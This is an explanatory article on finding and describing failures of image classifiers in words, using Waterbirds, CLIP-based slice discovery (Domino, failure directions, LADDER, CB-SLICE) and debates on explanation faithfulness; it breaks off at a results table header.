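# Debugging machine learning models with natural-language descriptions

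## What it means to debug a model in words

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. To make an image classifier that separates cats from dogs, a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers until the outputs fit a set of labelled photographs, and nobody writes down the rule. When such a model goes wrong, the fault is often in the examples or in what the model learned from them, rather than in a line of code. Debugging the model means finding out which inputs it fails on, why it fails on them, and what change to the data or the model would fix it.

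Researchers disagree about what debugging includes. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of work on models that process text, most of them simple text classifiers, found that some researchers consider debugging finished once the cause of an error is known, while others also require that the model be fixed. Researchers also define "bug" differently. Some use it for an implementation error, as in ordinary software, and others for an especially damaging or baffling mistake on a test. The survey defines a bug broadly as anything that contaminates the learning or prediction pipeline and so leads to wrong outputs, or to learned associations that will produce them later.

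Most tools for debugging machine learning models produce numbers or pictures, such as accuracy scores and heatmaps. Newer methods produce descriptions in words, such as "fails on waterbirds photographed on land".

### The Waterbirds case

That sentence could describe a fault that researchers once created on purpose. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They classed gulls, pelicans, puffins, mallards and similar species as waterbirds, and all others as landbirds. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The resulting dataset, Waterbirds, became a popular benchmark. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation*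 (2023) lists 4,795 training images, 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images.

The smallest of the four combinations, waterbirds on land, has 56 training images. If those are 5% of the waterbirds, the training set would have about 1,100 waterbirds and 3,700 landbirds, with about 180 of the landbirds on water.

Sagawa and colleagues then trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, to minimise the average error, as is usual. It classified every training image correctly. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations was 60.0%, where guessing between the two classes would give 50%. In another run, they stopped training early. Average accuracy was still 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst combination fell to 6.7%. Accuracy so far below chance is what one would expect from a model that relies on the background and mostly ignores the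 bird.

Average accuracy hides this because Sagawa and colleagues weighted it by each group's share of the training data, where waterbirds on land make up 56 of 4,795 images, or about 1.2%. A model could misclassify every waterbird on land and still score 98.8%. Training accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, since a large network can memorise those 56 images without learning anything that helps it classify new ones.

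### Error slices and their causes

A slice is a set of inputs that share an attribute: waterbirds on land, say, or photos taken at night. An error slice is a slice on which the model does markedly worse than it does overall. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, write the condition as e(S) ≫ e(X), where e is the error rate, S the slice and X the whole test set, and leave "much greater" to the reader's judgement. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, compare the slice with everything outside it and put a number on the gap:

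accuracy inside the slice < accuracy outside the slice − ε

In their experiments ε is ten percentage points. The worst combination in the bird data passes either test with room to spare.

Besides poor accuracy, Eyuboglu and colleagues require coherence, which means that the members of a slice must share a concept that a person who knows the field would recognise. Without this requirement, the set of all a model's mistakes would qualify, since its error rate is 100%, but it would show only which images the model got wrong. A slice discovery method, such as Domino, is an algorithm that searches a dataset for sets that meet both conditions when nobody has labelled them in advance.

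The same group surveyed published failures and identified three common causes. The first is that the training data contain few examples of a subclass, such as patients with an unusual disease. The second is that the model relies on a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not in general. The group gives the example of some models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays by relying on the chest drain, a device that doctors insert as treatment. These models make frequent mistakes on patients who have no drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. The third cause is mislabelled data. If the people who sorted the birds had put many of the terns among the landbirds, a classifier would have learned the mistake. If the test labels contained the same mistake, mislabelled terns that the classifier identified correctly would count as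 errors.

Waterbirds on land fall under two of these headings because they are rare and they break the correlation between bird and background. We can't tell from the slice's name which matters more, and the two problems need different fixes. In this dataset, an easy test is to paste the same gull onto a lake and then onto a forest. If the classifier's answer changes, the classifier is relying on the background.

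Zhang and colleagues give a slightly different list, which includes unseen data instead of wrong labels. They trained a shape classifier only on orange triangles and green squares, so it could be using either colour or shape to decide the label. Testing it on more orange triangles and green squares would not reveal which one it uses.

### Matching sentences to images

To describe a slice in words automatically, a program must measure how well a phrase fits an image. Many methods do this with a shared image-text space, a vector space in which an image and a sentence that describes it lie in similar directions. The best-known such space comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI released in 2021.

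One of the networks turns an image into a vector of several hundred numbers, and the other turns a sentence into a vector of the same size. The program rescales each vector to length one. The training data are images with the captions that people gave them. Comparing every image with every caption in a batch of 1,000 pairs yields a million similarity scores, of which only 1,000 belong to true pairs. After each batch, training adjusts both networks so that the true pairs score higher and the mismatched ones lower. Nobody has to label "water" or "forest" as an attribute, because the words are already in the captions.

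The score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors x and y:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

When both vectors have length one, the denominator in cosine similarity is 1, so the score is just the sum of their entry-by-entry products. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. To find the background of a bird photo, a program encodes the photo and the sentences "a photo of a bird on water" and "a photo of a bird in a forest", then picks the sentence that scores higher against the photo.

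In practice, the cosine similarity between an image and even a perfect caption is well below 1. Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP's vectors for an image and its caption were 1.18 apart on average in a standard set of captioned photographs. For vectors of length one, that distance corresponds to a cosine of about 0.3. Image and sentence vectors sit in separate regions of the space, and the gap between them is roughly the same vector everywhere. This gap shifts all the scores for one image by a similar amount, so it largely preserves the ranking of sentences, but a score of 0.3 means little on its own. The gap also varied less for averages over a class of images than for single images, which gives some reason to expect a sentence to fit a group of photographs more reliably than it fits any one of them.

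This calculation does not use the bird classifier. The score only compares a photograph with a sentence, so to learn about the classifier, someone has to combine the score with a record of which photographs the classifier got wrong. The diagnosis will then also miss any distinctions that CLIP misses.

### What a description is for

A saliency map shows how much each part of one image contributed to one prediction. A probe tests whether a small classifier can detect a chosen concept, such as "water background", from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an image. A sentence can also express a claim about a whole set of images, including ones nobody has collected yet, in terms that other people can check and dispute.

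People want such claims for several purposes, which are easy to confuse. Someone debugging the bird classifier may want to find a recognisable set of images on which it fails, name the failure so that colleagues can look for more cases, learn its cause, or get guidance on a repair. An outside auditor may want a record of known faults, to hold the maker accountable. Zhang and colleagues make one of these distinctions when they separate error slices, which concern when a model fails, from influential attributes, which concern why.

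The description "fails on waterbirds photographed on land" is useful for finding and naming a failure, but it is a mediocre guide to repair because it doesn't give the cause. An engineer who had only that description might reasonably collect 500 photographs of gulls in forests and retrain, without ever checking landbirds on water. "Relies on the background" describes the cause better and suggests a repair that breaks the link between bird and background for both kinds of bird. But an auditor couldn't use it to learn how often the classifier fails, or on which birds, because it includes no failure rate and doesn't identify a set of images.

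A description of causes can also cover bugs that produce correct answers, which no list of error slices will contain. For example, the classifier correctly labels a gull on the ocean "waterbird", but it does so because of the ocean. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, call such bugs "right for the wrong reasons" and point out that the usual performance measures miss them as long as the test data come from the same source as the training data.

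### Faithfulness, plausibility, coherence and coverage

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, while plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a person, regardless of faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for conflating the two, which they considered dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

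Explanations in words are especially likely to convince readers without being faithful to the model, because fluent text is persuasive. One common design trains a separate text generator on human-written explanations, so it learns to write what a person would have written. Jacovi and Goldberg note that nothing in this procedure guarantees faithfulness. Lipton (2016) had made the same point in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* about a software agent whose verbal explanations came from a second model, trained on the explanations of human players. He added that people also give unfaithful explanations. Admissions officers, for example, have attributed decisions to an applicant's "leadership" when the real reason was race or gender. In the case of the bird classifier, most birdwatchers would find "mistakes gulls for pigeons in poor light" plausible, but the description would be false if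 the network relied on the trees to identify the birds.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate an explanation cannot test its faithfulness. If people could tell what the model was really doing, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings can only measure plausibility. Better performance by people who use the explanation does not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever a text model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its outputs.

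They also want faithfulness tests to exclude human-made correct answers, because those bring in a view of what the model ought to do. This is awkward for failure descriptions, since error slices are defined using such answers. The solution is to separate claims about the model's behaviour from claims about its computation. Anyone with enough labelled photographs can count errors to confirm that a classifier fails on waterbirds on land, but a correct count is not enough to show that it fails *because* it relies on the background.

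There is little evidence so far on how much plausibility and faithfulness differ in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared them for explanations that language models gave of their own answers, and found that more plausible explanations tended to be more faithful. The plausibility scores came from another language model, GPT-4o, rather than from people, and the paper urges caution because the sample was small. A convincing explanation may therefore be weak evidence of a faithful one, but the judge would need much stronger evidence.

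Any explanation shorter than the model loses information, so it will misdescribe the model's behavior on some input, and a critic can always find one. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and kinds of input, rather than require perfection. For example, "relies on the background" may describe the classifier's behavior well for gulls in a forest but poorly for a pelican that fills the frame.

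Descriptions of failures should also have coherence and coverage. A slice is coherent if its images share a concept a person would recognise. Coverage is the share of the model's failures that the descriptions account for. There is a tradeoff between the two. A list of every misclassified file has complete coverage but no coherence, while "fails on puffins in bamboo" might be true and coherent but cover only a handful of images.

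A correct description of a model's failure can cover only a small share of its errors. The ordinarily trained bird classifier had an overall error rate of 2.7%. If its worst combination was waterbirds on land, an error rate of 40% on 1.2% of the weighted total contributes just under half a percentage point, about a sixth of all its errors. A description of that failure would be true, coherent and worth acting on, but it would leave out most of the errors. The fraction would change with a different mix of birds and backgrounds even if the model stayed the same, which is a reason to report coverage together with the data used to calculate it.

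### Why people want interpretability, and how they test for it

Describing a model's failures in words is part of a larger effort called interpretability, whose purposes were disputed well before anyone described error slices this way. In 2016, Lipton reviewed the literature and found papers that called their models interpretable without saying what that meant or why it was desirable. He sorted the motives for interpretability into five: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. He thought all five involved a mismatch between the score that training optimises and what matters once the model is in use.

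The bird classifier illustrates the problem of transferability, which is whether a model will keep working when conditions change. Lipton's example is a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. In the records, patients with asthma died less often because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, these patients would have lost the care that lowered their risk. High accuracy on data like the training data doesn't protect against this kind of failure, or against the bird classifier's errors on gulls in a forest.

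Trust is the hardest item on the list to define. Lipton observes that if it only means expecting good performance, accuracy figures should be enough and interpretability adds nothing. But trust can also mean being comfortable with handing over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. Handing over control does no extra harm when a person would have made the same mistakes. This classifier gets gulls in front of trees wrong, which hardly anyone would, so a human check is still useful whatever the model's average accuracy.

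The other motives bear on debugging less directly. Scientists hope that a model's associations will suggest causes they can test, though an association alone doesn't prove a cause. Doctors and other decision-makers want more from a model than its output. Fairness is again the auditor's concern. Lipton says an explanation given to someone affected by a decision should rest on falsifiable claims and give that person a way to contest them. Unlike a heatmap, a plain sentence about a simple set of cases meets these requirements rather well.

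Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem leaves out something they care about. People do not ask for explanations from machines that sort letters by postal code, because they can state everything they want from those machines and check it. "Classify these birds correctly on average" is an incomplete statement because it does not require the answer to depend on the bird.

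Doshi-Velez and Kim's more lasting contribution is a scheme for testing explanations at three levels. At the most demanding level, real users do the real task. For the bird classifier, this could mean giving descriptions of its failures to some of the engineers who have to repair it but not to others, then counting the faults each group finds. Doshi-Velez and Kim would also compare the descriptions with explanations written by people. Such experiments are slow and expensive, but they directly measure whether the descriptions help engineers find faults.

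A cheaper level of evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task. An experimenter can give laypeople the description "relies on the background" and a photo of a puffin in a forest, then ask them to predict the classifier's output. If they correctly predict "landbird", they have learned something about the model from the description. Another version asks people which of two explanations is better. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, this comparison measures only plausibility.

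The cheapest level of evaluation uses a proxy measure that a computer can calculate without human participants. For example, Eyuboglu and colleagues take the ten images that a method ranks highest in a slice it has discovered and count how many belong to a slice already known to be in the data. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept proxies mainly when earlier experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks something useful, or when a method is too immature to justify the cost of such experiments. Without evidence from those experiments, a good proxy score doesn't show whether the method would help an engineer.

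This scheme conflicts somewhat with Jacovi and Goldberg's warning, because the system with the highlighted commas would pass at the top level. That may be acceptable to someone who wants only a better classifier, since they can judge the repaired model by its results. An auditor who will quote the explanation as the reason for a decision needs a stricter test.

### Krishnan's objection

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether interpretability should be the aim. Krishnan argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people often want interpretability only as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination. If they can achieve that end another way, they don't need an interpretation, and treating the lack of one as the problem narrows the range of solutions. Pedeferri (2021), a summary of the paper under the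 same title, highlights another of its arguments, that explaining what caused a network's output does not justify the output, any more than a report on someone's neurons justifies their opinion. Pedeferri also notes that Krishnan does not claim to have a decisive case for giving up concepts such as interpretability.

An obvious alternative way to debug a model is to examine the data and test the model on them. *EIS II*, a forum post in the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, draws on Krishnan for a parable about a real incident in 2015, when a Google image service labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. In the parable, one researcher makes a laborious study of the neurons involved, and an edit based on her theory gives the model a new fault. Another researcher, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices how few Black people there are in the training data and suggests a more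 representative set, and retraining mostly fixes the problem. The parable is a fair reminder that an explanation of a network should be compared with what an afternoon of looking through the dataset would reveal, though it isn't evidence of how often the simpler approach works better.

The bird case supports Krishnan less than it first seems to. Sagawa and colleagues exposed the failure without an explanation method, by sorting the test images into four groups and computing the accuracy on each. But they knew which groups to make because they had pasted in the backgrounds themselves. They had also split each kind of bird equally between water and land in the test set. If its 5,794 images had followed the training mix, only about 68 would have been waterbirds on land, and an accuracy of 60% on those images would have been uncertain by about 12 points either way. For the other datasets in the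 same paper, of celebrity faces and sentence pairs, they could not produce more examples of the rare groups.

The main reply to the objection is that a test set shows only the failures it contains. Zhang and colleagues think test sets typically cover a small percentage of the ways a model can fail in use. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly say that nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might go wrong.

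Even when a failure appears in the test set, someone still has to notice it. Idahl and colleagues took a set of film reviews, removed every negative review that contained the word "movie", and trained a text classifier on the rest. Its accuracy on test reviews with that word was 47.5%, no better than chance. But fewer than 3.3% of the reviews contained the word, so someone reading examples at random would seldom have seen one, and nobody would have computed the accuracy on those reviews without first suspecting the word.

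The reply does not apply to every method that produces descriptions. A method that groups the errors in a test set and names the groups can help people notice problems, but it is limited to the images in that set. If the set has no waterbirds on land, clustering its errors will not produce the phrase "waterbirds on land". To get beyond those images, a method has to try conditions for which there are no photographs or look inside the network. The result is a conjecture, which can be settled by taking new photographs, for example of gulls in a wood. This is also the test that follows from Krishnan's argument.

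## Grouping a model's errors and naming each group

If a bird classifier gets 300 photographs in a test set wrong, someone can look through them all for a pattern, and that may well be the best plan. Checking every image becomes impractical with thousands of errors, and people tend to find the patterns they already had in mind. Slice discovery methods automate the search by grouping images that look alike and that the classifier gets wrong in the same way.

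Early methods left the naming to a person. GEORGE, for example, clusters a network's activations within each class, and Spotlight searches for dense regions where the network's loss is high. Someone then has to look at the photographs in each group and decide what they have in common. Domino (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) also proposes a phrase for each group.

### How Domino forms groups

Domino takes a set of labelled images that the classifier did not train on, along with the classifier's prediction for each one. It does not need access to the classifier's internals. A separate network, CLIP for ordinary photographs, turns each image into a vector called an embedding, which Domino compresses to 128 numbers.

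Domino then fits a mixture model, a statistical model in which every data point comes from one of several hidden groups. Each group has a typical region of the embedding space (a bell-shaped cloud with a centre and a spread), a mix of true labels and a mix of predictions. One group might be centred on pictures of birds among trees, with 95% of its labels "waterbird" and 80% of its predictions "landbird". Fitting means adjusting all these quantities to maximise the log-likelihood of the data:

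ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

Here zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ is its label, ŷᵢ is the classifier's prediction, and P(j) is the share of images in group j. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating how likely each image is to belong to each group and updating each group's centre, spread and mixes to fit its likely members.

The exponent γ sets how much weight the labels and predictions get relative to the embedding. With γ = 0 they get none, and images are clustered by appearance alone. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10. Suppose one group gives the prediction "landbird" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3. With γ = 1, an image that the classifier called a landbird fits the first group three times better as far as the prediction is concerned. With γ = 10 it fits 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times better, which is enough to matter alongside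 the 128 numbers that describe the image's appearance. A high γ favours groups in which the model fails, possibly at the expense of coherence, and a low γ does the reverse. They advise users to lower γ when the groups look incoherent and raise it when the model performs well on them.

A simpler approach is to append the model's loss on each image to the embedding and run a standard clustering algorithm. This often missed the failing groups, probably because the embedding's other dimensions outweighed the loss.

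A good model predicts most groups correctly, so Domino fits 25 groups and returns only those whose labels and predictions differ most. To measure this, Domino sums, over classes, the absolute difference between each class's share of the labels and its share of the predictions. The waterbird group above scores |0.95 − 0.20| + |0.05 − 0.80| = 1.5, and a group without errors scores 0. But a group made up half of waterbirds called landbirds and half of landbirds called waterbirds would also score 0, although every prediction in it is wrong. Domino makes such mixtures less likely by starting each group from images that all have the same label and the same prediction.

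### From a group to a phrase

Domino names each group with a phrase from a list of candidates. For a dataset of everyday objects, Eyuboglu and colleagues made the list by putting each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia into the template "a photo of [word]". For celebrity portraits, they had a language model fill the gaps in thirty templates and kept the 10,000 most natural results. For chest X-rays, they used passages from about 160,000 doctors' reports.

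To name a group, Domino averages the group's embeddings, subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, and picks the phrase closest to the result. Without the subtraction, the closest phrase is usually the name of the class, which the user already knows.

A made-up example with two dimensions shows the effect. Let the first dimension measure how birdlike something is and the second how much sky it has. A classifier keeps missing a group of birds in flight, and the vectors are:

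| | Birdlike | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the group | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average of all bird photos | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| The word "bird" | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| The word "sky" | 0.2 | 0.95 |

Without subtracting the class average, "bird" scores 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.81 and "sky" scores 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.635, so the group gets the useless name "bird". Subtracting the average leaves (0, 0.4), which scores 0.04 for "bird" and 0.38 for "sky", so the group is named "sky".

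The name therefore describes how the group differs from the rest of its class. For waterbirds on land, the difference from the average waterbird should point towards words such as "forest". That is the right name, but the calculation would give the same name if the classifier failed on those images for an unrelated reason, such as poor light under the trees. The calculation also returns a phrase for a group whose images have nothing in common, because some candidate must have the highest score.

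A group's name can also mislead because it covers more images than the group itself. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, give the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that searches for errors could return only the other 10% as a group. The user would then see a group called "zebras with people" with an accuracy of zero and wrongly conclude that the classifier fails on all such photographs.

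### The test on 1,235 settings

To measure how often Domino succeeds, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings with known faults, using images of everyday objects, celebrity faces and chest X-rays, and recordings of brain activity. Each setting had a dataset, a trained model and a slice on which the model did at least ten percentage points worse. Following common causes of failure in the literature, they made a subclass rare (1% to 10% of its class), made the label correlate with another attribute (at 0.2 to 0.8), or mislabelled 1% to 30% of a subclass.

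Domino found 36% of the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%.

Some of the misses may not be mistakes, because a network trained on real photographs can have other coherent failures that nobody labelled, and a method gets no credit for finding them. To rule this out, the researchers also simulated models by drawing random predictions that were right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% outside it, so there was almost certainly no other coherent failure to find. With these simulated models, an average of 5.7 of the top ten photographs in Domino's best-matching group belonged to the slice.

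The researchers scored the names on photographs only. The correct name, or a dictionary synonym, ranked first among thousands of candidates in 34.7% of the settings with a rare subclass, 41.0% of those with a planted correlation and 39.0% of those with wrong labels. It was in the top ten in 57.4%, 55.4% and 48.7% respectively. Picking at random would almost never succeed, so the naming step works to some extent. But most of the top-ranked names were wrong, and a user with a real model doesn't know the correct name in advance.

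On correlation slices in photographs, Domino's mixture model did worse than a baseline that ignores the content of the images. The baseline groups images by true label and prediction, the cells of a confusion matrix, so two classes give four groups. Correlation slices account for 706 of the 1,235 settings. But on rare and mislabelled slices, the mixture model had about twice the precision of the next-best method.

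The baseline does well because a strong correlation puts similar errors in the same cell of the confusion matrix. If a classifier relies on the background, most of the waterbirds it calls landbirds may be on land, so that cell is already the slice. But this depends on the mix of images. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) used a validation set with 775 waterbirds on water and only 44 on land. Its ordinary network classified 96.1% of the former and 75.0% of the latter correctly, which works out at about 30 errors on water and 11 on land, so the cell for misclassified waterbirds would consist mostly of birds on water. It is sensible to check the confusion matrix first, since that takes little effort, and then use clustering for the errors it doesn't explain. Domino's naming step could be applied to the cells as easily as to its own groups.

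In an independent test, Plumb and colleagues trained networks to detect squares in generated pictures, and mislabelled some combinations of shapes and colours so that the networks would fail on them. Each network had one to three such faults, and Domino recovered 64% of them on average. With real photographs and a more lenient standard, it recovered 38%. Every method they tried did worse as the number of faults rose, largely because the methods merged separate faults into one group. Past benchmarks, including Domino's, used models with a single planted fault, so Plumb and colleagues think those results may be too optimistic. Merged groups are especially hard to name, since the average of two unrelated sets of images may not resemble either.

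*FailureAtlas* (2025), which presents a method for finding failures in image generators, also describes clusters of this kind as often hard to interpret because the embeddings mix several attributes. It contrasts clustering with methods such as HiBug, which label images with attributes before looking for failures.

### Failure directions

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, replaced the clusters with a single straight cut. They take the validation images of one class, such as "old" in a classifier that judges whether a face is old or young, and mark each image +1 if the classifier got it right and −1 if it got it wrong. They then train a second, very simple classifier to predict these marks from the CLIP embeddings. It is a linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary that separates two sets of points with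 the widest margin. Its output for an embedding x is

h(x) = w · x + b

where w is the vector at right angles to the boundary, also called the normal vector, and b is a constant. Images with very negative values resemble the classifier's mistakes. The direction −w points from the easy images to the hard ones, and Jain and colleagues treat it as the failure itself.

To describe this direction in words, they take a reference caption r, such as "a photo of a person", and a list of more specific captions. For each specific caption c, they compute (c − r) / ‖c − r‖, which isolates what the extra words add, and feed the result into h. The caption with the most negative value describes the hard images. Domino uses a similar subtraction, but with average images instead of captions. Using captions avoids relying on a group's average, which can happen to lie near an odd phrase.

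The second classifier is linear, so it can only learn a simple pattern. If the mistakes have nothing in common, it will do badly on images it hasn't seen, so its accuracy on those images shows whether there is a pattern worth naming. Jain and colleagues trained face classifiers on data with increasingly strong correlations between age and gender, and the second classifier's accuracy rose with the strength of the correlation.

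In their main test on faces, the training data had four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test images but 89% of those the method flagged as likely errors. It is fairer to compare the 89% with these two groups' share of the classifier's actual errors, which should be about 70% given its accuracy on each of the four groups. The flagged images therefore included a higher share of these groups than the actual errors did, but the difference is smaller than the comparison with 33% suggests.

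The captions were recognisable but imperfect. For the class "old", the top caption for hard images was "a photo of a young woman who has an oval face". The gender is right, and "young" may reflect that these women look young for their class. Domino's phrases for the same classifier included "a photo of tina turner" and "a photo of a compelling man". Jain and colleagues attribute the difference to Domino's use of averages, but the two methods also drew on different lists of captions. Domino's list came from a language model, while Jain and colleagues' list combined age and gender with facial attributes from the dataset's labels, so it contained no celebrity names.

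To test naming alone, the researchers used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses. They removed 75% of one subclass from each class in the training data, for example most of the beavers from the aquatic mammals. Given five captions, one for each subclass, the method ranked the depleted subclass as hardest in 80% of the classes, and first or second in 95%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Domino's 35% to 41%, because choosing one caption from five is far easier than choosing one from thousands. The researchers had also chosen to deplete the subclass on which an earlier model did worst, which would have made it easier to find.

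The signal was weaker on data with no planted fault. In one test, a network detected fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. X-rays taken from front to back, as is usual for patients too ill to stand, made up 38% of the images without fluid, but 55% of the network's errors on those images and 60% of the images the method flagged. The difference is modest, but the network may have been treating the patient's position as a sign of illness, which would be useful for a hospital to know.

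The method finds one direction per class, so it can't separate two unrelated failures in the same class. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that Domino suits that case better, since it can put the two failures in different clusters.

### Names from an outside model

Both methods describe a classifier's mistakes using CLIP's embeddings of the images. The two groups got worse results when they used the classifier's own internal representation instead. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests, precision was nearly 15 percentage points higher with CLIP embeddings than with the activations of trained photo classifiers.

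Jain and colleagues explain that their face classifier fitted its training data perfectly, so it had probably memorised the few old women in it. Its activations for those women could then be quite different from those for old women in the test set, and no single direction would capture both groups. In practice, a support vector machine trained on these activations mostly reproduced the classifier's own confidence and predicted that every training image was easy to classify. Features from Inception, another outside network, worked almost as well as CLIP's, which suggests that independence from the training data matters more here than any link to language.

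This doesn't always hold. On Plumb and colleagues' generated images of coloured shapes, the two methods that used the classifier's own activations recovered 88% and 79% of the faults, while Domino recovered 64%. The better of the two, PlaneSpot, reduces the activations to two dimensions and then clusters them together with the classifier's confidence. On photographs it recovered 48%, still more than Domino, but the other method recovered only 14%. CLIP was trained on photographs, so it is probably at a disadvantage with coloured shapes. Eyuboglu and colleagues also found that a classifier's own activations did nearly as well as CLIP when the fault was a spurious correlation. That makes sense, since a classifier that relies on the background, for example, has to represent it in its activations.

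Konforti and colleagues' more basic objection is that explanations from an outside model are "disconnected from the analysed model" and its decision process, so they can be inaccurate or misleading and can reflect the outside model's biases. In one of their examples, a classifier of celebrity faces had misclassified a group of women, and Domino's naming step labelled the group "man".

How much this objection matters depends on whether someone reads the name as a claim about the classifier's behaviour or about its computation. An outside model can suggest where a classifier fails without any information about the classifier's reasoning. The objection matters when someone reads "forest" as the reason for the errors. It also matters when the outside model can't detect the relevant distinction, because then it will never propose a correct name. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*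 (2025), which presents a later slice discovery method, defends outside features as acceptable and generally adopted. Its method found low-accuracy slices with every pretrained network it used. This is better evidence than common practice, but it only shows that outside features can help find groups, not explain them.

One compromise is to start from the classifier's activations and translate them into the shared image-text space. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) does this with a learned map. It averages the translated activations of correctly classified images in a class, subtracts the average for misclassified ones, and looks for captions that match the difference. For waterbirds, it retrieved captions about gulls and ducks on the ocean. It then gives the 200 best-matching captions to a language model, which proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on. For each attribute,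 it collects the images that seem to lack it and checks whether the classifier's error rate is higher on those images.

Ghosh and colleagues report that on medical images, LADDER's precision was about 50% better than that of Domino and another clustering method, Facts. They also built a test in which all the images of one class had a yellow box to the left of a red one. LADDER identified the spatial arrangement as the problem, which a list of single attributes such as "yellow" and "red" could not express. But the translation can only preserve what the image-text space can represent, so distinctions that CLIP misses are still lost. A language model may also propose chest drains based on its general knowledge of X-rays, whether or not the classifier uses them, so the final check is essential.

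*GH-ESD* (2025) moves further from clustering and applies to models that locate and outline objects in a scene. A language model generates hypotheses about how objects relate to one another, a vision-language model finds the objects that fit each hypothesis, and a statistical test checks whether errors increase under the proposed condition.

### Clustering by mispredicted concepts

Konforti and colleagues respond to their own objection with CB-SLICE, a method that debugs a different kind of model, the concept bottleneck model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) introduced these models, which first predict a set of human-readable concepts, such as "black bill", "medium size" and "lake", and then predict the label from those concepts alone. A user can overwrite a predicted concept, which is called an intervention, and see whether the label changes. In the 2020 paper, correcting two concepts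 cut the typical error in one medical task from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

CB-SLICE begins by looking for the concepts that matter most to the errors. For each misclassified image and each concept i, it computes

Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · D(ŷ with i absent ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ · D(ŷ with i present ‖ ŷ)

where ĉᵢ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, ŷ is the model's original distribution over labels, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The method averages this score over the errors in each class and keeps the ten highest concepts.

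Because of the weights in the formula, a concept can get a low score when the model is confidently wrong about it, even if correcting it would fix the answer. For example, if the model gives "lake" a probability of 0.99, setting it to "present" changes nothing, and the effect of setting it to "absent" gets a weight of only 1%.

The next step groups the misclassified images with a mixture model, much as Domino does, but uses the predicted concepts instead of CLIP embeddings. Extra terms in the training objective encourage images in the same group to share both true and predicted concept values. To explain each group, the method intervenes again, changing one concept at a time and measuring how much an image's probability of belonging to the group changes. The concepts with the largest effect become the group's keywords, each marked as present or absent and as correctly or incorrectly predicted.

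These keywords give more information about the causes of errors than a phrase from Domino can. In one group of landbirds that the model misclassified as waterbirds, CB-SLICE identified a wrong prediction of "medium size". About 94% of the images with that concept in the dataset are waterbirds, so this mistake pushed the model towards the wrong class. The water in the background could not fully explain the errors, because the model correctly classified about 80% of landbirds on water. In another test, a model had to add two handwritten digits. In one group it misread a 3 as a 2, which calls for better training on the shape of the digits. In another group it read both digits correctly but got the sum wrong because that pair was rare in the training data. These two faults need different fixes, but they would be indistinguishable in a list of failed images.

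The keywords are still only partly linked to the model's reasoning. The last set of interventions measures what puts an image into a group, not what would correct its label. Only the initial filter takes the label into account, so a keyword is a concept that has some influence on the errors and helps define the group. Konforti and colleagues judged the quality of the explanations by looking at examples and did not measure faithfulness.

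The table shows how well CB-SLICE recovers known slices for concept models that learned the concepts first and the labels afterwards. The first number in each cell is the precision among the top ten images of the best-matching group, meaning the share of them that belong to the known slice. The second is the precision for the whole group.

| Method | Waterbirds | Celebrity faces | Cats and dogs | Digit sums |
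|---|---|---|---|---|
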